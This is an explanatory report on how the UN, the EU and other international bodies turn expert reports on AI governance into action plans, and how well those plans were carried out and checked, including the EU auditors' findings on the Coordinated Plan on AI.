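# From Expert Report to Action Plan: How International Bodies Have Followed Up on AI Governance Reports

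## How an expert report becomes a published action plan

International organisations and summits regularly appoint experts to write reports that assess artificial intelligence (AI) or advise on how to govern it. For an expert report to have any effect, officials or diplomats have to turn it into an action plan, a published document that sets out what will happen next, and governments, companies or international offices then have to put it into practice. Advice can get lost at any stage, partly because one group usually commissions the report, another writes the plan and a third carries it out.

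Most of this work happens in a few settings. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, each with one vote and none with a veto in the General Assembly, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and agrees standards for them. The leaders of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet every year, together with the European Union. The G7 has a rotating presidency and no permanent secretariat. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host government led the work on its own summit's texts.

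### The steps

Most of the steps are publicly visible in the UN's newest AI process. In September 2024, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They took another eleven months to decide how the two would work.

The process starts with a mandate, which commissions the report and sets what the experts may write, by when and for whom. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the panel to produce one summary report a year and present it at the Dialogue. They also told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that this leaves the process reliant on voluntary contributions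 and whatever help existing organisations can give.

The mandate also determines whether the experts may make recommendations or only assess. If they make recommendations, anyone can later compare these with the plan and see what is missing. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a new policy dialogue at the UN in 2024, and governments took up the idea in the Compact, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue. The new scientific panel has a narrower task, since its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in July 2026 because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The restriction may well protect the science, but it leaves the choice of what to do to whoever drafts the plan, without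 expert recommendations that governments could later be criticised for ignoring.

Governments can also take part in the assessment itself, as they do in the older UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to define these panels' questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts keep control of the evidence. Governments that have approved a summary presumably find it harder to disown later. But their involvement slows the work. A climate assessment takes six to seven years and a biodiversity assessment about three, whereas the UN's AI panel, which works independently of governments, reports annually.

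Once the report is out, governments may endorse it, welcome it, or merely take note of it. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) established that these two phrases express neither approval nor disapproval, so a plan that only "notes" a recommendation contains no commitment to act on it. Some governments object to the experts themselves. The Inquirer reported a US representative's statement on the scientific panel: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Governments that accept the exercise may still want different things from it. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares what states said at the meeting. The EU, Australia and Uruguay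 spoke explicitly of international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

Someone must then draft the text. A secretariat, an organisation's permanent staff, can write quickly and precisely, but mostly about what its own organisation will do. A host government can build a text around its own priorities but needs other governments to endorse it. Negotiators can commit their governments, so they argue over wording. For the Global Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who write a summary of what they heard. The UN presents this as a deliberate design that lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of a formal negotiation.

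Before the first Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed a more demanding 24-month process for negotiating a roadmap. They argued that global dialogues often fail because they produce principles without political support or follow-through. The first six months would go to consultation and mapping existing initiatives. A year of thematic meetings would follow and lead to an interim report from the chair. In the last six months, the drafters would issue a zero draft (the first full text put to negotiators), revise it after regional consultations and send the final version to the General Assembly.

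Resolution 79/325 went through many rounds of negotiation, which are dated in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline. Consultations began on 17 January 2025, and outside organisations had three weeks in February to send written comments. The zero draft came out on 19 March. Diplomats went through it five times by 12 May, then went through a revised text three times, and further revisions followed on 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. Many of the changes were to single phrases. In the UN draft of 4 June 2025, the panel was to issue "scientific assessments". The UN draft of 24 June 2025 changed this to "evidence-based scientific assessments" and added "balanced geographic representation" on the panel. The first change adds little to the meaning, but the second affects who gets a seat. Both phrases are in the final resolution.

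The organisers of the first Dialogue received 1,532 written submissions, but participants in a Geneva discussion that the Global Network Initiative helped organise complained that nobody could see how such input shaped the results.

A text can be adopted by consensus, by vote or by endorsement. The UN's guide to its own decision-making defines consensus as adoption without a vote. This does not require unanimity, because a government may dislike parts of a text, say so on the record and still let it pass. Member states adopt roughly 80 per cent of General Assembly resolutions this way, partly because no one can force them to carry out a resolution and a government that voted against one is less likely to try. But the need for consensus also encourages vague wording. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on fuller operating principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution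 out of expediency. When governments vote, a majority can pass a sharper text over the objections of states whose cooperation it may need. Summits often rely instead on endorsement, in which each government or company decides whether to publicly support a non-binding text.

Outsiders cannot check a plan until it is published. The co-chairs of the July 2026 Dialogue did not publish their summary until September, and the word "finally" in the title of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* shows impatience with the wait.

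Monitoring and review come last and get the least attention. The UN's guide for people who run student simulations of the General Assembly divides the Assembly's work into debate, negotiation, decision, implementation and reporting, and notes that the simulations stop after the decision. Real processes sometimes stop there too. In resolution 79/325, member states provided for a review of the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, but they did not require themselves to report what they had done about the panel's findings. Where monitoring exists, it may take the form of self-reporting, in which those who made a promise describe their own performance, or a milestone tracker, which is a public list of promised steps with a deadline and status for each. Auditors sometimes examine the record independently, and outside researchers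 score some governments' compliance.

### What each kind of document obliges

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the title may suggest what the parties intended but does not determine whether they must register the text as a treaty. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states "whatever its particular designation", and a declaration as a generally non-binding statement of principles. The table shows the usual legal force of the documents relevant here.

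| Document | Who agrees to the text | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that become parties | Its parties must comply under international law |
| General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by consensus or by vote | A recommendation to states, but an instruction to the UN's own offices |
| Recommendation of the OECD or UNESCO | The organisation's member states | No legal duty; members should try to carry it out and may have to report |
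| Compact | Whichever governments negotiate it | Depends on its form; the Global Digital Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution and has no more force than one |
| Declaration | The governments that adopt or endorse it | Usually a political or moral commitment only |
| Code of conduct | Its drafters, then each company or state that signs up | Voluntary, unless a law or contract incorporates it |
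| Co-chairs' summary | The chairs alone | Nothing |
| Host's statement | The host government alone | Nothing for anyone else |

Non-binding documents still differ a good deal in political weight. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments, with the expectation that governments "will do their best to implement them". It has a separate category for outcome documents, which ministerial or other high-level meetings issue when they end. It says that these usually contain general principles or long-term goals. A committee monitors how states carry out UNESCO's recommendations, according to the Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*. A co-chairs' summary is one of the weaker forms. After a meeting organised by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, officials from the United Arab Emirates and France signed the agency's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs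 Statement* (2025). They could speak for themselves but not for the governments attending. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says that the Global Dialogue's summary also has less political weight because nobody negotiates it.

Member states can use a General Assembly resolution to instruct the UN itself or to make recommendations to one another, and this difference probably explains some of what happens later. Officials have a clear order when a resolution tells the UN to do something, such as set up a panel or hold a meeting. The panel did publish in July 2026, and the Dialogue met that month. No one has the authority to make member states follow the recommendations they address to one another.

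### What makes an action checkable

Legal force is not all that matters. A binding duty to "promote cooperation" is hard to breach, while missing the deadline on a voluntary promise can embarrass a government. Outsiders need a follow-up commitment, which is a specific promise by a named government, company or organisation to do something after the report or summit.

Other sentences don't say who must act, so no one could fail to comply with them. A typical one appears in the co-chairs' summary of the 2026 Dialogue, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. After describing the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, the co-chairs concluded that sustained investment, closer cooperation, partnerships and "access to relevant technologies and resources are therefore essential".

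A rewrite of the part about access, with invented details, might read: "By 31 December 2027 the International Telecommunication Union will provide 10 million hours of AI computing time to universities in 30 countries that have no AI data centre of their own. Three named donor governments will pay the 30 million dollar cost. The Union will publish the hours used in each country every quarter." This version has a responsible body, a deadline, a budget and a measure, so a journalist with no inside knowledge could check at the start of 2028 whether the Union had kept the promise. Co-chairs avoid writing like this because they have no power to commit the Union's staff or any donor's budget, and because each added detail gives some government a reason to object.

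Even this version commits the owner only to an output, something produced or delivered, such as computing hours, a guideline or a training course. An outcome is the change the output was meant to bring about, in this case perhaps that researchers in those 30 countries build or test AI systems that they could not have before. Outputs are quick to count and mostly within the owner's control, while outcomes take years and have other causes as well, so a good plan will usually need a measure for each. Readers who don't distinguish the two can easily mistake activity for progress. For example, the UN reports that its Partnerships Hub, an online showcase for the first Dialogue, displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, but that count doesn't show how many were new, were funded or helped anyone.

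### The nine cases

The nine processes below run from the UN's panel on digital cooperation, which reported in 2019, to the UN Scientific Panel's report of July 2026. In each, an international body or a summit drew on expert work about AI, and a public text of promises followed or is scheduled. The drafters include UN officials, the European Commission, UNESCO's member states, the G7, summit hosts, companies and a commission on military AI. The link between expert advice and promise is looser in some cases, notably the G7's Hiroshima Process and the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul (their policies for limiting severe risks from their most capable models). Those two are included because the promises were specific enough to check.

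The same questions apply to every case: who drafted the plan, what it kept from the report, what was carried out and by when, and who checked progress other than the people who had made the promises. Because the cases were chosen for their public record, reports that received no reply are underrepresented. The cases can therefore show how follow-through succeeds or stalls once a plan exists or is due, but not how often expert reports on AI lead to a plan.

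## The UN Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, 2019 to 2023

The earliest of the nine processes began in July 2018, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity under co-chairs Melinda Gates, a philanthropist, and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In June 2019 the panel published *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, an expert report on internet access, skills, human rights, security and how countries cooperate on digital matters. Only one of its dozen or so recommendations was specifically about AI.

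Guterres responded on 11 June 2020 by launching a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, issued as document A/74/821 (United Nations, 2020). Its promises included an advisory body on AI, which he did not set up until October 2023.

### How officials drafted the plan

Guterres assigned the follow-up to Fabrizio Hochschild, a senior UN official who was also preparing the organisation's 75th anniversary. Hochschild's team emailed more than 400 organisations to ask how they wanted to act on the recommendations. More than 80 had replied in writing by late 2019, when the team summarised the responses in the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*.

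The team then organised round tables to work on the recommendations. Each was to have three "champions", including one from the UN, and 10 to 20 other participants from different regions. At their first meetings, planned for that December, they were to agree on milestones, indicators and a realistic result for the General Assembly session opening in September 2020. By March 2020 there were eight round tables, all meeting online. The team had chosen the champions from among volunteers for their experience, earlier involvement with the panel and geographic spread, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2020).

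The Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN* lists six champions of the AI round table: the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data innovation unit Global Pulse, Hochschild's office, and the institute itself, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute says these champions recommended the advisory body. The panel had not asked for one, so the Roadmap's main promise on AI came from the follow-up rather than the expert report.

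The Roadmap was a report by the Secretary-General, who could issue it on his own authority, so member states did not negotiate it. The round tables gave advice, but his staff decided what to do with it. This made the work fairly quick, taking a year from report to plan, and allowed Guterres to publish while some arguments were still unsettled. Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Hochschild's office were still leading the discussion of how to reorganise digital cooperation as a whole, and their draft paper, the United Nations' *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), is dated 20 July, more than a month after the launch.

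Negotiation would probably have been difficult. Hochschild's team had found that larger countries were resisting political commitments on digital security and internet governance. Many smaller states wanted those recommendations carried out but were reluctant to oppose a major power over them.

Because he avoided that fight, Guterres could only "call upon" governments and companies to do their part. His promises on the UN's behalf varied in firmness, and a digest on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade, ranked them by their wording. It placed "I will establish", which he used for a coalition on digital inclusion, at the top, and "I intend to establish", which he used for the AI advisory body, further down. He gave no deadline, size or budget for the advisory body, though he did set 2021 as the year for appointing an envoy on technology.

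### What survived of the panel's advice on AI

The panel's recommendation on AI was mostly about how people should design and check AI systems. The table compares its main points with the Roadmap.

| The panel's advice, 2019 | The Roadmap, 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should delegate life and death decisions to machines | Guterres quoted this with approval and linked it to his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but added no new action | Kept as a principle |
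| Designers should make it possible to explain AI decisions and to hold humans accountable for them | A general aim of AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable" | Softened |
| Audits and certification schemes should check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards | The advisory body could "exchange views" on standards and compliance | Dropped as an action |
| Governments, companies and others should work out together how to apply such standards | An advisory body with members from all these groups | Kept, in the form of a new institution |

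Guterres justified the new body by citing three problems: developing countries were largely absent from the main discussions of AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and public authorities lacked expertise. These concerns closely match what the round table's champions had in mind. The follow-up therefore shifted the focus from checking AI systems to which countries take part in discussing them. That suited the UN, which can bring countries together but has no means of auditing a company's products. The audits were also easy to drop because the panel had never said who should carry them out.

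The Roadmap was also cautious on issues other than AI. The panel had wanted a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security. Guterres wrote that such a statement "could help", and that his staff would keep exploring with member states "whether and how" to pursue it.

### Why the advisory body took three years

Guterres announced in January 2021 that Hochschild would be his technology envoy. Within days he put Hochschild on leave while UN investigators looked into three women's complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild had denied any wrongdoing, PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) noted that October, when there were first signs of a search for a successor. The investigation lasted a year and ended in his dismissal. Lederer's *UN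 terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*, for the Associated Press, reported that a UN spokesman gave no reasons because the process was confidential.

The envoy's post was still open on 27 January 2022, when ninety civil society organisations wrote to Guterres in APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders’ Position Paper* (2022). They called for publication of the candidates' names and a date for the decision, and sent a copy to the official temporarily running the envoy's office. Later that year Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

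Plans for the advisory body made little visible progress during this time. In April 2021 the UN was still consulting on it, partly through an online platform. The United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) still described it as a proposal. The call for nominations was open in September 2023, and Guterres formed the body the next month.

The UN's progress reports give no reason for the delay, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The best-documented possible cause is the vacancy in the envoy's post. The envoy was responsible for coordinating technology policy, and the envoy's office later provided the body's secretariat, so it is reasonable to think the lack of a permanent head contributed to the delay. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the office kept other parts of the Roadmap moving without an envoy, and at least nine months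 passed between Gill's appointment and the creation of the body.

A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for the delay. In *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations appealed for outside contributions to the body's work and secretariat. Officials also applied to a UN trust fund for $357,581 to cover twelve months from November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Almost three quarters of this was for bringing members to New York for a single meeting in December. The officials rated late or uncertain financing as a medium risk. This shows that the body began with little secure funding, but not that a shortage of money had held it up since 2020, because the application came after Guterres had formed it.

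There is even less evidence that governments blocked it. Those who replied to Hochschild's team generally agreed on ethical, human-centred AI, and large countries' objections were to other recommendations. Devex reported a turf war between Gill and UN agencies such as the ITU, but that was during the later negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

The Compact may at first have distracted Guterres's staff from setting up the body, and later pushed them to do it. Guterres proposed the Compact in 2021 and suggested that it could promote the regulation of AI, which gave his staff a newer and larger project covering some of the same ground. By 2023 it also gave them a deadline. The funding application says that the body was to make recommendations before the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where leaders were due to agree the Compact. The application also mentions "pressing technical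 breakthroughs". Public excitement after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably made the body easier to launch, though no UN document establishes this.

The body Guterres created also differed from the one he had promised. Under the Roadmap, its members were to be governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. The 39 people he appointed served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their organisations, as they noted in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Civil society groups had seen the risk of being left out. In Global Partners Digital's *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023), they reminded the UN of the Roadmap's planned membership and asked it to publish its selection criteria and allow six more weeks for nominations. Appointing individuals may have made the body more independent, but it also meant that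 their participation committed no government or company to anything.

### What the UN reported about its own progress

The envoy's office published two progress reports, both titled *Implementing the Secretary-General’s Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, in April 2021 and July 2022. The table tracks six promises through both reports.

| Promise | April 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body on AI | Consultations continuing | No mention |
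| Coalition on digital inclusion | A "network of networks" in design | No mention |
| Statement on digital trust and security | Still exploring it with governments | No mention |
| Baseline and targets for internet access | Working group drafting a framework | Targets for 2030 agreed and a first assessment published |
| High-level body for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy | Public consultation held | About to be set up |
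| Guidance on checking new technologies for human rights risks | In development | Still in development |

Both documents were selective self-reports. They presented highlights but did not list the promises or give the status of each. A reader could discover that the advisory body no longer appeared in the second document only by comparing it with the Roadmap. The promised coalition on digital inclusion fared no better, although "I will establish" was the strongest language Guterres used.

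Having an established agency with its own staff in charge seems to have mattered more. The ITU, which led the work on access targets, had been setting goals for the spread of broadband for years. The AI body depended on a new office that had lost its leader. But an established agency did not guarantee progress, as the UN's human rights office was in charge of the human rights guidance and had not finished it after two years.

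When the reports give figures, most of them measure outputs. Giga, a project run by the UN and its partners, aims to connect every school in the world to the internet. In April 2021 the envoy's office reported that Giga had mapped over 800,000 schools and connected almost 3,000 in pilot projects. In July 2022 the office reported that more than one million schools had been mapped, over 40 per cent of them without a connection, but gave no new figure for how many Giga had connected. It also reported more than $25 billion in pledges to a separate coalition for internet access, but did not say how much had been spent.

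### The Geneva Plan of Action

The UN already had a digital plan, the Geneva Plan of Action. Governments negotiated it in December 2003 at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on spreading the benefits of computers and the internet. They set ten targets to meet by 2015. Most were to connect a type of place, such as villages, schools, libraries or hospitals. One of the few with a threshold was that more than half of the world's inhabitants should have information and communication technologies "within their reach".

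The governments had not decided how to measure progress on the targets. The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of international organisations, took on the task and published a full set of indicators in 2011, when only four years remained. In its final review in 2014, the Partnership found that access had grown enormously, but it had too little data to judge progress on several of the targets.

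How far the world had passed the target of "more than half" depends on the measure used. According to the Roadmap, 93 per cent of the world's population lived within physical reach of mobile broadband or internet services in 2020, but only 53.6 per cent used the internet. In the least developed countries, 19 per cent did, far below the target.

In December 2025 the General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the summit's results. The follow-up includes revised indicators and a roadmap for each "action line", one of the subject headings UN agencies use to divide the work. A UN commission on science and technology must also send the Assembly a progress report every two years, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by the registry for German internet addresses. The Roadmap had no such schedule. The United Nations'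 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* page lists only the two updates, and the second came out over a year before the AI advisory body existed. Under a two-year rule, another report would have been due by July 2024, and the UN could have used it to explain the delay.

The agencies have also begun to combine their plans. On 20 April 2026 a network of 31 UN organisations presented a joint road map that assigns activities under both the 2003 summit and the Global Digital Compact, to avoid duplicating work. During the review, a proposal to give this network an advisory group from outside government had failed to win a majority. In May 2026 the network created its own consultation group of 15 to 20 members from governments, companies, civil society and research. The group will meet online three times a year and once in person, so outsiders will be consulted regularly, though UN bodies will still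 write the progress reports.

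## The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI and its audit

Unlike the UN Roadmap, whose only progress reports came from the office in charge of carrying it out, the European Union's first AI plan eventually got an outside check. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the plan in December 2018. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), a special report on that plan and its 2021 successor. The auditors found that the Commission had nearly met its early spending target but had not carried out the annual reviews it had promised, and that 20 of 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022 were late.

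### The plan came before the advice

EU leaders asked the European Commission in October 2017 to devise a European approach to AI. The Commission published a strategy in April 2018 and promised a plan by the end of the year. In June it set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had barely started work when drafting of the plan began. According to the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Commission officials prepared the plan with representatives of the member states, Norway and Switzerland at several meetings between June and November.

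The drafters therefore had no recommendations from the group to accept or reject. Instead they described what the group would do. The plan's annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), says that the experts would draft ethics guidelines and propose policies on investment and regulation. The main texts appeared in this order:

| Date | Text | Written by |
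|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Coordinated Plan | Commission, with member states |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Expert group |
| June 2019 | Policy and investment recommendations | Expert group |
| February 2020 | White Paper on AI, with a public consultation on regulation | Commission |
| 2021 | Revised Coordinated Plan | Commission |

The governments had agreed on a "rolling" plan with a review every year, so officials could have added the group's advice in a 2019 or 2020 edition. They produced neither, and the advice had to wait for the 2021 revision.

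The auditors found that the ethics guidelines the Commission published were not binding on member states or on the Commission's own management of EU funds, and that no institution was responsible for ensuring that everyone applied them in the same way. The Commission set no rules on ethical AI for Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. Under the next programme, Horizon Europe, applicants had to describe the ethics of any AI in their projects. The Commission also published an expert group's guidance for these applicants, but stated that it was not official EU guidance.

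In June 2019 the High-Level Expert Group also recommended a strategy for member states to coordinate their enforcement of existing rules on AI. The Commission mentioned this strategy in the 2021 plan but did not carry it out, so comparing only the two texts would wrongly suggest that the recommendation succeeded. The nearest equivalents were narrower efforts, such as a joint investigation of ChatGPT that national consumer protection authorities began in 2023.

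The work on regulation went further. The 2020 consultation helped prepare the AI Act, a binding law that the Commission proposed in 2021.

### What the auditors examined

The 2018 plan contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states. Its main target was at least €20 billion of public and private investment in AI across the EU in 2018–2020, rising to €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission was to contribute €1.5 billion in the first three years and then at least €1 billion a year. The plan also encouraged every member state to adopt a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Governments and the Commission were to choose indicators that year and monitor progress annually. Because many of these promises had a date or a number, the plan was far easier to audit than the UN Roadmap.

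The auditors read the Commission's internal and public documents and interviewed its officials. They surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, received 20 replies, and interviewed three of the authorities. They extracted grant data from the Commission's management systems to work out how much it had spent. They also checked ten completed research projects, four of them in person, and compared the EU's plans with American and British ones. They did not examine skills, where national measures were larger, or the text of the AI Act.

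### What they found

The EU exceeded its investment target for 2018–2020, but the auditors still criticised the target. The Commission had no documented assessment to justify the figure and had not specified how to measure it. It left the figure unchanged in 2021, even though the gap between American and European investment had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The target measured only the amount invested, and the plans had no targets for what the money should achieve.

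Monitoring was weaker still. The Commission wrote a single internal report in 2022 instead of annual reviews. It covered only some of the Commission's own actions and none of the recommendations to member states. The count of late actions, which the auditors published in an annex, nonetheless comes from this report. Delays were most common among actions for particular sectors, such as health and farming, with 11 of 16 late. Only two of the nine actions meant to ensure that AI "works for people" were late.

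The promised regularly updated indicators never appeared. The Commission's in-house research centre produced a one-off AI index in 2022, but its mandate covered only data for 2019 to 2021. The Commission therefore had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023, when generative AI was transforming the market.

Coordination with the member states depended on a group of national officials that had no terms of reference or high-level mandate. The Commission consulted it mainly when preparing plans and its own actions. The group did not coordinate research priorities, although research received the largest share of public support for AI. Only ten member states had published a national strategy by the mid-2019 deadline, five of them before the plan existed. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. Because the plan did not oblige governments to do anything, the Commission could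 not tell how much each would contribute to the €20 billion.

Many of the delays concerned facilities to help smaller companies use AI:

- EU law required a network of digital innovation hubs, which advise companies on new technology, by April 2022. Most of the first 136 hubs started in January 2023.
- The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion for sites where companies could test AI products. By the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €110.8 million to four sites.
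- A programme to help public bodies adopt AI was due in 2021. The Commission launched a study instead.

The auditors attributed much of this to the late adoption of the Digital Europe Programme, which was to pay for the facilities. The Coordinated Plan had made promises that depended on a budget the EU had not yet agreed.

The auditors also found problems that a list of completed actions would not show. The Commission had launched an investment scheme for AI and blockchain companies, as promised, but the auditors examined 20 of the 155 companies the scheme had funded and found substantial evidence of AI or blockchain innovation at only six. More than half of the scheme's EU funding had gone to companies outside the EU.

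### What the Commission accepted and rejected

The European Commission (2024) replied to each recommendation in writing. It accepted four and rejected four.

| Recommendation | Auditors' deadline | Reply | The Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess and justify the investment targets | From 2025 | Accepted | The 2018 target was out of date |
| Agree national investment targets with member states | End of 2024 | Rejected | National targets could lead to duplicated and fragmented investment |
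| Monitor the plan regularly | From 2025 | Accepted | It would do this with the OECD |
| Evaluate the need for a financing scheme for small AI companies | Mid-2025 | Rejected | Existing programmes already offered support, and a new one could overlap with them |
| Give small companies a single access point to AI facilities | Mid-2026 | Accepted | The innovation hubs could play this role |
| Label AI spending consistently across the EU budget | End of 2025 | Rejected | Programme rules did not guarantee the necessary data, and collecting it would burden recipients |
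| Set AI-specific performance targets and indicators | End of 2025 | Rejected | Programmes had their own indicators, and more would add to reporting |
| Follow up on research results after projects end | End of 2025 | Accepted | It would send questionnaires one to four years after each grant |

The Commission's objections to extra paperwork were reasonable, but they fit poorly with its promise to monitor the plan regularly. It rejected both consistent labels for AI spending and AI-specific measures of results.

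Such labels affect how much AI spending is counted. For 2021 and 2022, the auditors counted €1.4 billion, 30 per cent below the €2 billion target. The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion, at least 50 per cent above the target. The auditors had counted signed grants with terms such as "machine learning" in the project title, so they would have missed AI projects without such terms in their titles. The Commission counted money in its calls for proposals and used broader labels for AI, so its figure probably included grants it had not yet signed and projects in which AI played a minor part. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether the Commission met its target.

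The two sides also disagreed about the European Innovation Council, an EU programme that funds start-ups. The auditors found that its investment fund had paid out €43.8 million in equity for AI by the end of 2022. The Commission cited over €440 million in grants and proposed investments for AI companies in 2021–2023. Payments can come years after commitments, so a report that counts only commitments will overstate a programme's progress.

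Member states also responded formally in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024* (2024). They largely endorsed the auditors' recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants “more investment” in AI*. They agreed that AI projects needed measurable targets and indicators, provided these did not add to the burden on recipients. On this point they were closer to the auditors than the Commission was.

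### The AI Continent Action Plan of 2025

The European Commission published a new plan, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), on 9 April 2025. It covers computing power, data, the use of AI by businesses and public bodies, skills, and help complying with the AI Act. Torchio (2025), in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, noted that the plan drew on another expert report, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's study of European competitiveness.

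The plan's strongest feature is its dates. All but one of its 32 key actions have at least a rough date, often a particular quarter. The plan is less precise about who must deliver them. It makes the Commission responsible for nearly all of them, sometimes with EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers, but rarely specifies a department. It assigns no key actions to the member states, which avoids the coordination problem of 2018 but leaves out the governments that control most public spending on AI.

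The plan has few indicators. It includes some figures, such as a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but most of the key actions are outputs, such as launching a call or adopting a strategy. The Commission left indicators for particular industries to later talks with companies and did not promise regular progress reports on the plan as a whole.

The table compares some of the promises with what had happened by 2026. Most of the information on delivery comes from the Commission's own account, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026).

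| Action | Promised date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers | All 13 selected sites working by the end of 2025 | 19 factories by April 2026 |
| Strategy on data for AI | Third quarter of 2025 | Launched in November 2025 |
| AI Skills Academy | Second quarter of 2025 | Still in preparation in April 2026 |
| Help desk for the AI Act | July 2025 | Launched by April 2026 |
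| Strategy for AI use in industry and government | Third quarter of 2025 | In place by April 2026, with funding calls worth up to €1 billion |
| Official call for AI gigafactories | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened on 30 July 2026 |

The gigafactories are the plan's most ambitious item. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as the largest AI factories. The official call came seven months late. By then the Commission had raised the number of sites from five to seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* put the hoped-for funding at over €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*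 (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. The notice for a November event, EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), still referred to "future AI Gigafactories".

The closest thing to an outcome measure is the share of businesses that use AI, which rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 13.5 per cent in 2024. Digital Watch's *EU’s 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress* reports that it had reached nearly one in five. The EU's target for 2030 is 75 per cent, according to the auditors. Businesses would have adopted some AI without any EU plan, so even the growth so far is weak evidence that the plans worked.

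### Why the auditors found more

On the plan's first anniversary, the European Commission announced that "progress is visible across all five pillars", in a press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The milestones it listed as "achieved so far" included 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories and a European AI innovation month that was still six months away. The list omitted the missed date for the official gigafactory call. It also omitted a law on cloud computing and AI that the Commission had promised to propose by March 2026, so readers could not tell whether the proposal was late.

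None of this is necessarily dishonest. People who report on their own work start from what they have done, whereas the auditors started from what the Commission had promised and looked for evidence of each item. The auditors could also check whether an output had been useful. One EU-funded project on cybersecurity for driverless cars produced a series of plans for exploiting its results, which grew from about eight pages to 117. People reporting on their own work could have counted those plans as deliverables, but the auditors found that the project had led to no commercial product.

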